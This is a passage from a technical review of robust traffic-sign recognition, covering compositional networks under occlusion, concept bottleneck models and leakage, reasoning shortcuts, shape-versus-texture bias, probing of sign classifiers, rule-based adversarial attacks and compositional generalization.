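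| The same, plus a standard network (usual setting) | 93.0 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 75.8 | 22.5 |

The last three rows show Cosgrove's repairs. Fine-tuning trains the network to predict the class from each position separately and counts only the most confident position. This produces more specific parts, such as one for the digits 70. The other repair comes from *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019). A standard network classifies each image first, and the compositional network takes over only if the standard network's confidence is below a threshold. The cautious setting passes more images to the compositional network.

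The repairs restored clean accuracy to 93.0% but raised the texture attack's success rate from 23.7% to 64.4%. However, the cautious setting classified more images correctly than the original compositional network under the texture attack, though fewer under Sparse-RS. Even the best result is poor for a car, since almost half the signs were still misread when a patch covered 1% of the image.

### Why small details and robustness conflict

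The made-up scores also show why speed limits are difficult. On a clean 30 sign, the templates for 30 and 80 both score −1 at each of the eight positions without the distinguishing digit. At the ninth position, the 30 template scores −1 and the 80 template gets the outlier score of −5. The correct class therefore leads by only 4, whereas the uncovered positions alone gave the stop sign a lead of 24. Small differences in lighting or alignment at the other eight positions can cancel a lead of 4.

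The outlier model works because it prevents any small region from deciding the class, but the value of a speed limit can only be read from a small region. Fine-tuning gives the digits more influence, which improves clean accuracy but also gives more influence to a patch that imitates a digit. Adding the standard network creates another weakness, because an attacker who makes that network confidently wrong doesn't have to fool the compositional one.

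If a patch hides the digit completely, no classifier can recover the number from the image. Cosgrove and colleagues found cases where the network correctly located the patch but still misclassified the sign as a similar one. They suggest letting the system answer "uncertain" when something covers much of the object, so that the car can drive more cautiously or rely on another sensor. They did not test this, but it would suit speed-limit signs, because the map of ignored regions could show that the patch covers the digits.

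### Newer networks without built-in parts

Most early comparisons used vehicles and standard networks that are now old. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 23 other classes, many of them animals, taken from videos with real occlusion. The researchers trained every network only on unobstructed images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the images that people also classified.

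| Classifier | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional network | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Swin, best version (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

Each column covers only 184 images, but chance is unlikely to explain how far the compositional network trails. Kassaw's team suggests that it did worse because the objects and scenes were more varied. Animals also change shape as they move, which fixed templates handle badly, and Kortylewski and colleagues had already named such objects as an area for improvement. Signs are rigid, so the result doesn't rule out compositional networks for them. But transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image, have no built-in parts and still handled accidental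 occlusion almost as well as people did. The comparison did not include patch attacks.

The idea of ignoring regions that don't fit also works with newer networks. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) uses features from DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, to identify 196 kinds of car. It compares each region of an image with reference pictures of unobstructed cars, one per class, and paints plain grey over regions that look out of place. It then estimates how much of the image is covered and chooses a classifier trained for that amount.

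This raised Gijzen and colleagues' accuracy measure by 18.5 points over ordinary training on covered cars, averaged over increasing levels of occlusion. They also found that foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey areas of the same size, so a covering object's appearance interferes with recognition in addition to hiding the car. The occluders were artificial, as in most of the vehicle tests.

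### Predicting named concepts first

The parts in a compositional network need not correspond to anything a person would name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead made one layer of a network predict a list of named concepts. The final prediction is *f(g(x))*, where *g* predicts the concepts from the image *x*, and *f* uses only those predictions. The researchers compared three ways of training:

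- **Independent.** *f* learns from the true concept labels, while *g* separately learns to predict them.
- **Sequential.** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from its predictions, including the mistakes.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising the error on the final answer plus *λ* times the error on the concepts.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. On the birds, the standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the other two about 24%.

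On the x-rays, the sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images was as accurate as the standard network trained on all of them. But each image came with ten concept labels as well as the grade, so a quarter of the images had 2.75 times as many labels as the standard network used. On the birds, the joint model was only slightly better than the standard network when data were scarce, and the sequential and independent models were worse than the standard network at every training set size.

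For a simple linear version of the problem, Koh and colleagues derived a bound on the benefit. Take an input of *d* numbers, *k* concepts, and noise of variance *σ_C²* in the concepts and *σ_Y²* in the final label. With many training examples, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, as a fraction of the standard model's, is at most

*[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)*.

With ten concepts, 1,000 input numbers and concept noise a tenth as large as the label noise, this is 0.1. If the two noise levels are equal, it is about 0.5. Concept labels are therefore most valuable when they are more reliable than the final label. They may be more reliable than a doctor's overall grade, but the class of a traffic sign is usually as certain as its shape.

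Concepts can also make a model more robust. Koh's team pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network had an error of 62.7%, while the bottleneck models had errors between 48% and 50%. Many species have black wings, so the bottleneck models learned that concept against many backgrounds and could not rely on any one background to predict it.

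### Correcting a concept by hand

A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can replace it and let *f* recalculate the answer. In a simulation on the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the result assumes the user makes no mistakes.

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a well-informed choice of which concepts to correct could reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual method, for the same number of corrections. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) choose the concepts by approximating *f* with a set of simple decision trees, which show which combinations of concepts most affect the answer.

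*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same idea to written captions. A text classifier predicts the class from a caption of the image, and a user can edit the caption. On the 20 most frequently misclassified classes in each dataset, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points. The test shows that the classifier uses the concepts. However, the added concept was the one most typical of the correct class, and choosing it requires knowing the answer, so a real user's edits might help less.

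A moving car cannot wait for a person to confirm that a sign is octagonal, but a stored map or another sensor might correct the network's concepts instead. Engineers can also correct concepts afterwards to find which one caused a mistake.

### One network per concept on traffic signs

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) applies named concepts to GTSRB, using a separate network for each shape, colour, digit and symbol. Each class has a list of the concepts that should be present, and the system chooses the class whose list is closest to the networks' outputs, a step that needs no training.

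The team used the lists to find a dangerous weakness before training any network. A yield sign is a triangle with no symbol, so its list differed from those of most warning signs by only one concept. If the system missed the symbol on a warning sign, it would mistake the sign for a yield sign. The team replaced "triangle" with two concepts, one for triangles pointing up and one for triangles pointing down, which increased the difference from one concept to three.

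Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If two lists of concepts differ in three places, the correct list is still the closer match when one concept is wrong. Two warning signs with different symbols differ in only two places, so a missed symbol leaves them tied. Some speed limits differ in only one place. A 120 limit contains the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a 20 limit contains 0 and 2, so missing the 1 gives a 120 sign the same list as a 20 sign. Changing the shape concepts would not fix this, because both signs are round.

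The complete system reached 97.66% accuracy. The researchers then added pictures from African, Arabic and Belgian collections to the training data for four weak concept networks. Each concept network needed only pictures labelled for its own concept, whereas an end-to-end classifier would have needed a merged dataset with matching classes. The system's accuracy rose to 97.83%, or about 21 more test images classified correctly. The network for the exclamation mark improved from 91.1% to 95.5%, but the gains for the other three were smaller than the variation between training runs.

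Both totals are below the 98.31% that a single convolutional network scored in the 2011 competition. Heidemann's team used a deliberately simple design and aimed to make targeted repairs easier. They did not compare it with an end-to-end network trained on few images, so the experiment shows how to reuse data from other countries but not how much data the concepts save overall.

### Do the concepts cost more than they save?

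As the x-ray result shows, the main objection to named concepts is that somebody has to label them. Koh and colleagues reply that the extra labels may be easy to get compared with new images. A doctor already examining an x-ray can note a bone spur in little extra time, while a new x-ray needs another patient.

Labelling whole classes takes even less work. In *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition* (Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert, 2019), one person labelled 386 object categories with a vocabulary of 159 attributes in three days. The manual already provides most of this information for traffic signs.

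Tokmakov's team used such labels to help a network learn new classes from very few pictures. They first trained it on familiar classes, rewarding it when its description of an image resembled the descriptions of the correct attributes. The new classes needed no attribute labels. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the correct new class was among the network's five best guesses.

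| Pictures per new class | Birds, plain | Birds, with attributes | Scenes, plain | Scenes, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 35.4 | 43.4 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 45.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 68.9 | 73.8 | 56.4 | 65.9 |

With one picture per class, the attributes added 6.4 points for birds and 8 points for scenes. On the familiar classes, which had plenty of pictures, they added only 2.5 points for birds and 1 point for scenes. The saving in pictures was modest, because adding a second picture per class helped slightly more than adding attributes. The results also come from a small network from 2019, and pretrained models have since changed the baseline.

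Tokmakov and colleagues also tried requiring an image's description to equal the sum of its attributes' descriptions. This reduced accuracy on scenes, where the list of attributes left out too much. Their better method lets part of the description hold information that the attributes don't cover. Incomplete lists cause the same problem in concept bottleneck models, where the designer must decide whether information outside the list can affect the answer.

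### Information that leaks past the concepts

A network may send extra information through the concepts even if the designer forbids it. Suppose a joint model has to tell a 30 limit from an 80 but has a concept only for the circle. It could learn to give the circle a value of 0.91 on 30 signs and 0.99 on 80 signs. Both values mean "circle present", so the concept is always correct, yet *f* can recover the number from the second decimal place. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, by

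*I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)*,

where *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another, *Ĉ* is the predicted concept, *C* the true one and *Y* the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example with photographs of people, in which a model hid the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped it to predict "male".

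Leakage makes explanations and corrections unreliable. An engineer who sets the circle's value to exactly 1 would erase the hidden number. Koh and colleagues had found a similar failure in 2020, when a joint model trained with very little emphasis on its concepts became slightly less accurate after they corrected those concepts.

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, so researchers have developed separate tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* compares two simple classifiers, one using the true concepts and the other the predicted ones. If the predicted concepts identify the class better than the true ones, they must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate this information directly, but have tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

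The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an improvised bottleneck. Rounding removes information hidden in the decimals, but it also removes real uncertainty about the concept. In Heidemann's system, it reduced accuracy from 97.66% to 96.01%. Harmful leakage probably does not explain the difference, because each concept network was trained separately and the final step did no learning, so training did not reward the networks for encoding the class in their outputs.

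*In Defense of Information Leakage* points out that blocking all other information can also make a model much less accurate. Some designs therefore give *f* a direct connection to the image. This is reasonable if accuracy is the only aim, but the concepts then no longer fully explain the answer. For a safety-critical sign reader, it seems better to add the missing concept, such as the digits, if somebody can identify it.

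### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also reach the right answer when its concepts mean something different from their names. This is most likely when a designer supplies the rules and the correct answers but no concept labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always stops correctly. But if an ambulance reuses these concepts with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will ignore pedestrians too.

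Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and show how to count them. Each true situation *g* is a combination of concepts, and *α(g)* is the combination that the network reports. If *β* is the rule that turns concepts into an answer, training accepts every *α* for which

*β(α(g)) = β(g)* for all *g* in the training data.

The car has four possible situations. The network must report a clear road correctly, since any other report would make the car stop. In the three situations that require stopping, it can report any of the three combinations that mean "stop". This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acceptable mappings, and only one of them is correct. More pictures do not help, because the count already assumes that all four situations occur in training. Other information does reduce it:

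| Added to the training | Mappings that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| A requirement that different situations get different reports | 6 |
| A second task, in which an ambulance stops only for pedestrians | 4 |
| Separate detectors, one seeing only the traffic light and one only the road | 1 |

The last row strongly supports using separate components, but that depends on dividing the image reliably. Marconato's team found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets, and found no remedy that worked in every case.

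The problem is hard to measure in real driving scenes. BDD-OIA, a common test set, has 16,000 training frames with labels for four actions and 21 concepts, according to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that a model can confuse pedestrians with red lights on this dataset without increasing its training loss.

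The concept labels also have faults. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that in some frames, pedestrians are labelled only if they made the car stop, so a detector that finds every pedestrian would seem to make mistakes. Some concepts also have only a few examples. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) therefore adds artificial traffic scenes. Its tests cover concept bottleneck models, ordinary networks and systems with rules.

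Traffic signs create a similar ambiguity, because every octagon in GTSRB carries the word STOP. Heidemann's networks for these two concepts could both learn the word, or both learn the outline, and still score perfectly on the test set. The octagon also lacks the benefit that Koh's team found for black wings, because only one class of sign has that shape.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes interventions in which a user edits the image to add or remove a concept, and these could expose the problem. Painting out the word on a stop sign should change the output for "STOP" but not for "octagon". KEMLP avoids much of the ambiguity because its border detector never receives the pixels of the word.

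## Do networks trained end to end already use shape?

The argument for explicit components usually assumes that an ordinary network relies on low-level cues, such as surface patterns, and gives little weight to shape. For traffic signs, the evidence so far is mixed. In the 2011 German competition, most methods confused signs of the same general shape, so the outline must have influenced their answers. But stickers led Eykholt's network for American signs to label a red octagon "Speed Limit 45", even though American speed limit signs are white rectangles. Most research on the question uses photographs of animals and everyday objects instead of signs.

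### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. Combining 160 objects with 48 textures gave 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose a category, without being told to prefer shape or texture. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

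If *nₛ* answers match the shape and *nₜ* match the texture, the shape bias is

*nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)*.

The calculation excludes all other answers. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest, to 17.2% for VGG-16, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. ResNet-50's top label for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

The training data help explain this. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain an object's outline. The correct ImageNet class was among its top five predictions for 70% of images. A network that can classify images this well from texture gains little by learning shapes.

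The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The small-patch network reached only 10% accuracy on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn shape. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. Joint training also reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. Geirhos's team attributed this improvement to the new reliance on shape, since rain or snow disturbs a surface pattern more than an outline.

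### More shape, but not more robustness

Repainting the training images makes texture useless, but it also makes the images much more varied, and either change could explain the gain. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by using edge maps, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, and all reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered photographs.

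| Added to ordinary training photographs | Conflict images classified by shape (of 100) | Classified by texture (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

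Edge maps raised the number of shape-based answers more than repainted photographs did, but the network trained with them was slightly less robust than one trained only on ordinary photographs. The most robust network gave fewer shape-based answers than any other network trained with added images. Variety in the training images therefore explains the robustness better than shape does. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that as shape bias rises, robustness to changes of style usually rises, but robustness to noise falls. A developer who trains a sign reader to rely on outlines should not expect it to cope better with a noisy camera at night.

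Mummadi's team also tested whether ordinary networks lack shape features or have them but make little use of them. They froze the convolutional filters of a normally trained network and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift the filters' outputs. Adjusting these numbers on repainted photographs raised the number of conflict images classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. Adjusting them on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. The team concluded that the useful features were already there but had little weight. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because rescaling the outputs at every layer also changes which features the later layers compute.

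### Removing one cue at a time

The conflict images have several faults. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. When *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) faded the background to white, shape bias rose in every model tested, in one case to nearly 100%. The borrowed texture also carries colour and fragments of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

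Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This is a problem in practice because the standard test only lets a network choose among 16 categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. The original scores are therefore based on images that the networks mostly cannot recognise.

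Burgert's team damaged one cue at a time instead of setting cues in conflict. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disturb the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to break up local shape as well. They smoothed away texture with a bilateral filter, which the Surrey sign reader also uses, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images under these conditions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what the same people or network achieved on the original images.

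| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. But the columns are hard to compare because the treatments differ in strength. By the team's measures, the filter leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. Comparisons within a column are safer. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%, so this network does depend on texture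 more than people do. Better training of the same architecture narrowed this gap and more than doubled the score in the local-shape column. CLIP came closest to people overall.

When Burgert's team trained the same architecture on other kinds of image, it relied more on texture for aerial photographs and more on colour for several sets of medical images. Results from ImageNet are therefore weak evidence of which cues a sign classifier uses, especially since signs have flat colours and almost no texture for it to rely on.

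### Corners and whole outlines

Local shape and overall shape would protect a sign reader against different changes to a sign. Every corner of a stop sign has an angle of 135 degrees, so a network could learn to recognise the sign from a single corner. That network would tolerate stickers over most of the sign, but might be fooled by a sticker with such a corner printed on it. A network that checks for eight corners in their proper places would be harder to fool.

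Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid is a weak test of this ability, since each square may still contain a recognisable part of the object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so they differ only in arrangement. A network scores a point only if it names both correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

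Scores varied widely across the 86 networks. ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, and a vision transformer trained on class labels got 23.6%. A transformer of the same size got 77.8% after training with SigLIP, which matches images with text, as CLIP does. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal whether a network ignores the arrangement of parts. Networks restricted to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so it is unlikely that the others succeeded by using the seams between tiles.

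Training on repainted pictures greatly raised shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. A network can apparently switch from texture to local contours without learning how the contours fit together. Doshi and colleagues found that DINOv2, which scored 61.1%, relies on exchanging information between distant parts of the image. Its score fell sharply when they limited each patch in the middle layers to information from its near neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant patches available.

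Across models, the anagram score also correlated more strongly with robustness to noise (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62). Recognizing whole shapes might help where a preference for contours did not. But models with high anagram scores also tend to be larger and to have trained on far more images, so the correlation cannot show whether whole-shape recognition, size or training data makes them robust.

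### What newer models do with both cues

Recent transformers seem to use shape routinely. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate objects from their backgrounds using transformers' internal values, then replaced the textures at random. The classifiers still worked for most of the transformers without retraining.

Kim and colleagues built a cleaner benchmark, with 6,000 images that isolate either a shape or a texture. An image scores 1/*r* when the network ranks the correct label in place *r* among all labels, so second place scores 1/2. The scores for shape and texture are averaged separately. DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP both had a clear bias toward shape, and the more accurate models were sensitive to both cues. Even the basic ResNet-50 was balanced, with texture accounting for 49% of its combined score, compared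 with 77% on the conflict images. The balance depends partly on which classes Kim's team chose, because the benchmark takes its shapes and textures from different classes, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on the original conflict images. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and their shape bias was between 53% and 74% when they picked a category from a list. In many of them, a CLIP network turns the image into numbers and a language model uses these to produce the answer. Gavrikov's team found that the numbers contained information about both shape and texture, but that the language model put nearly all its confidence in one cue and discarded the other. Changing only the wording of the question moved one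 model's shape bias from 49% to 72%. A component can therefore be available inside a model and still have no effect on a particular answer.

### Reading "red" and "octagonal" from a sign classifier

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, looked for components inside networks that had learned to classify German traffic signs from whole images and class labels. They froze each network and attached linear probes to its hidden layers. A probe for "octagonal" computes

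*c(x) = s(w · a(x) + b)*,

where *a(x)* is the list of values in a hidden layer for image *x*, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and *s* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe can only add up weighted values, so it cannot do much recognition of its own. If it works, the layer must already represent the concept in a simple form. Concept bottleneck models, in contrast, learn their concepts during the main training.

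Because the octagon and the word STOP always appear together on real German signs, Dankworth's team generated 7,227 artificial images of 64 by 64 pixels, each combining one shape, one colour scheme and one symbol on a random background. The shapes were a triangle, an inverted triangle, a circle, an octagon and a diamond. The colour schemes were red, blue, yellow with a white border, white with a red border, and white with black symbols. The symbols included STOP, the speed limits and pictures such as a snowflake. All shapes were equally common, as were all colour schemes, and each symbol appeared at least 15 times. Many of the combinations, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, do not exist on real roads, so a probe could not use one component to guess another. The team trained the probes on 60% of the images and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

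The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases that the probe finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Sign classifier | Colours | Shapes | All symbols | STOP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional network) | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.456 | 0.596 |
| M3 (convolutional) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.530 | 0.653 |
| ResNet-8 (convolutional) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.448 | 0.457 |
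| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.904 |
| Vision transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.223 | 0.196 |

Probes can therefore easily read shape and colour from all five classifiers, even in combinations the classifiers had never seen. Training on signs may not be the only reason, because colour is almost explicit in the pixel values of any image. Probing an untrained network would show how much of this information can be read without training.

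The symbol scores are harder to interpret. The transformer classified real signs with an F1 score of 0.917, which would be impossible without information about digits. Yet its probes mostly failed to detect the digits on artificial signs. The network may have learned to recognise "30 inside a red ring" rather than "30" wherever it appears. Another possible explanation is that there were too few examples, since the rarest symbols may have had only about nine training images. If the first explanation is right, these networks have separate components for shape and colour but lack the separate text component that the Surrey rule depends on.

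### Attacking a rule instead of a label

Besides ordinary attacks on the label, Dankworth and colleagues tested attacks on rules that connect the label to the probes' outputs, such as

*red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign*.

The attack searches for a small change to the image such that the probes detect red and octagonal but the classifier no longer labels it a stop sign. To make the search possible, the team turned each rule into a number between 0 and 1 with the Gödel t-norm, which the Surrey group had used in training. A standard white-box method then adjusts the pixels to lower that number.

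The reverse rule, *not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign*, can expose an inconsistency that checking only the label would miss. An attacked image may still get the correct label, "stop sign", although the octagon probe no longer responds.

On unaltered signs, the five classifiers satisfied between 83% and 94% of the rule checks. Under attack, this fell to 21% for LeNet-5, 27% for the transformer and 61% for ResNet-8, but only to 85% for M3 and 88% for VGG-16. An ordinary test would have detected most of these attacks because they also changed the label. They caused a wrong label on 69% of images for LeNet-5, 77% for M3 and more than 99% for the other three. Inconsistencies hidden by a correct label could therefore have occurred on at most about a third of the attacked images for LeNet-5, and on less than 1% for the transformer, ResNet-8 and VGG-16.

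The attacks were also very strong: they could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is more than twice the largest change in KEMLP's tests. One of the eight printed rules also looks faulty, because it makes "no entry" equivalent to a white circle with a red border, and every speed limit sign fits that description too. And an attack that makes a probe give the wrong answer does not prove that the classifier no longer represents the octagon, since the classifier never uses the probe's output.

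### Retraining on broken rules

Dankworth's team retrained the classifiers on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On unaltered German signs, the classifiers retrained on rule attacks had F1 scores between 0.927 and 0.993, about the same as those retrained on ordinary label attacks. Against label attacks, the classifiers retrained on rule attacks scored between 0.664 and 0.938, while none had exceeded 0.114 before retraining. Retraining on label attacks worked better for every network, with scores between 0.667 and 0.943.

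The team also tested whether rule attacks could correct a network's reliance on a shortcut. They pasted a small coloured rectangle onto the training images, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could ignore the sign and classify the image by the rectangle's colour. The table gives F1 scores on the original signs.

| Classifier | Before retraining | After label attacks | After rule attacks |
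|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |

Dankworth and colleagues emphasise the advantage of rule attacks on the larger networks. This advantage is at most two points, and for ResNet-8 it is smaller than the variation between training runs. Attacks designed to make images satisfy the rules better, included as a control, brought the transformer to 0.925. Nearly all the repair therefore came from retraining on altered images of any kind. It may even have come from retraining itself, since the comparison does not include a version retrained only on clean images.

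The share of satisfied rules is also a poor measure of whether a network reasons correctly, as Dankworth's team acknowledges. After retraining on rule attacks, VGG-16 satisfied 95.6% of the rule checks, although its probe for the word STOP had become nearly useless, with an F1 score of 0.018. A rule about stop signs holds automatically when the classifier reports no stop sign and the probes do not find all the sign's components, as is the case for most images. The team kept the probes fixed while the network changed, so the network may still have represented the word in a way the old probe could not detect.

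### Present, but not reliably used

Networks trained end to end seem to represent the shape and colour of signs already. Simple probes detect both almost perfectly, even in networks that were not trained to identify them, but small changes to the image can make the predicted label stop matching the shape and colour. It is less clear whether the networks represent text, because the probes could not reliably detect symbols outside their usual surroundings. Older networks and transformers trained only on class labels largely failed to represent the arrangement of a whole shape, but many recent pretrained models do represent it.

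This weakens the argument for building an octagon detector because an end-to-end network lacks one. A developer could instead attach a probe to an existing classifier, using a few thousand generated images and no new photographs. But the probe would share its early layers with the classifier, so the two may well fail together. A separate detector's errors are more likely to be independent of the classifier's, and a rule such as KEMLP's ensures that the detector's output counts towards the decision.

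## Do models recognise combinations they have not seen?

A network that represents shape and colour separately should recognise a blue octagon after training on red octagons and blue circles. Researchers test this by withholding some combinations from training and then testing the network on them. Real signs are poorly suited to these experiments because road authorities never make most of the possible combinations. Controlled tests therefore mostly use generated images, in which researchers set every property.

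### Withholding pairs of properties

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studies two properties at a time, such as shape and colour, each with *n* possible values. The pairs of values form an *n* × *n* grid. Each value occurs in *k* training pairs, so training uses *nk* cells and testing uses the other *n*(*n* − *k*). With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, for example, a network trains on eight pairs and has to recognise eight new ones. Other properties, such as position or background, vary freely.

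The network was a ResNet-50, trained from scratch to name both properties of each image. Uselis and colleagues kept the version from training that scored best on the test images. A developer could not choose a version this way, so the results are optimistic.

When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training pairs, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs and much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy for the digit fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. The network probably did worse than chance because some pairs were missing from the training set. If the digit 3 appears in red and blue but never in green, green always rules out a 3 during training, and a network that uses this clue will misread green 3s. In every dataset, accuracy for at least one property fell much less,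 by 3% to 17%.

Adding more images of the same pairs did not solve the problem. Accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on new pairs after training on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images, and on up to 120,000 for two of the datasets. But this experiment was an extreme case because it used only one pair per value. If every octagon is red and every circle is blue, no number of images can show which label refers to the outline, just as a model cannot learn to separate the octagon from the word STOP using German signs. A test with two or three pairs per value would better show how far extra images can help.

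Accuracy on new pairs did rise with more variety, both when the team increased the number of values without adding images and when they kept the number of values fixed and trained on more of the pairs. In the first case, the team always withheld one pair per value, so the share of missing pairs fell from a third with three values to a tenth with ten. Both improvements may therefore come partly from training on a larger share of the possible pairs.

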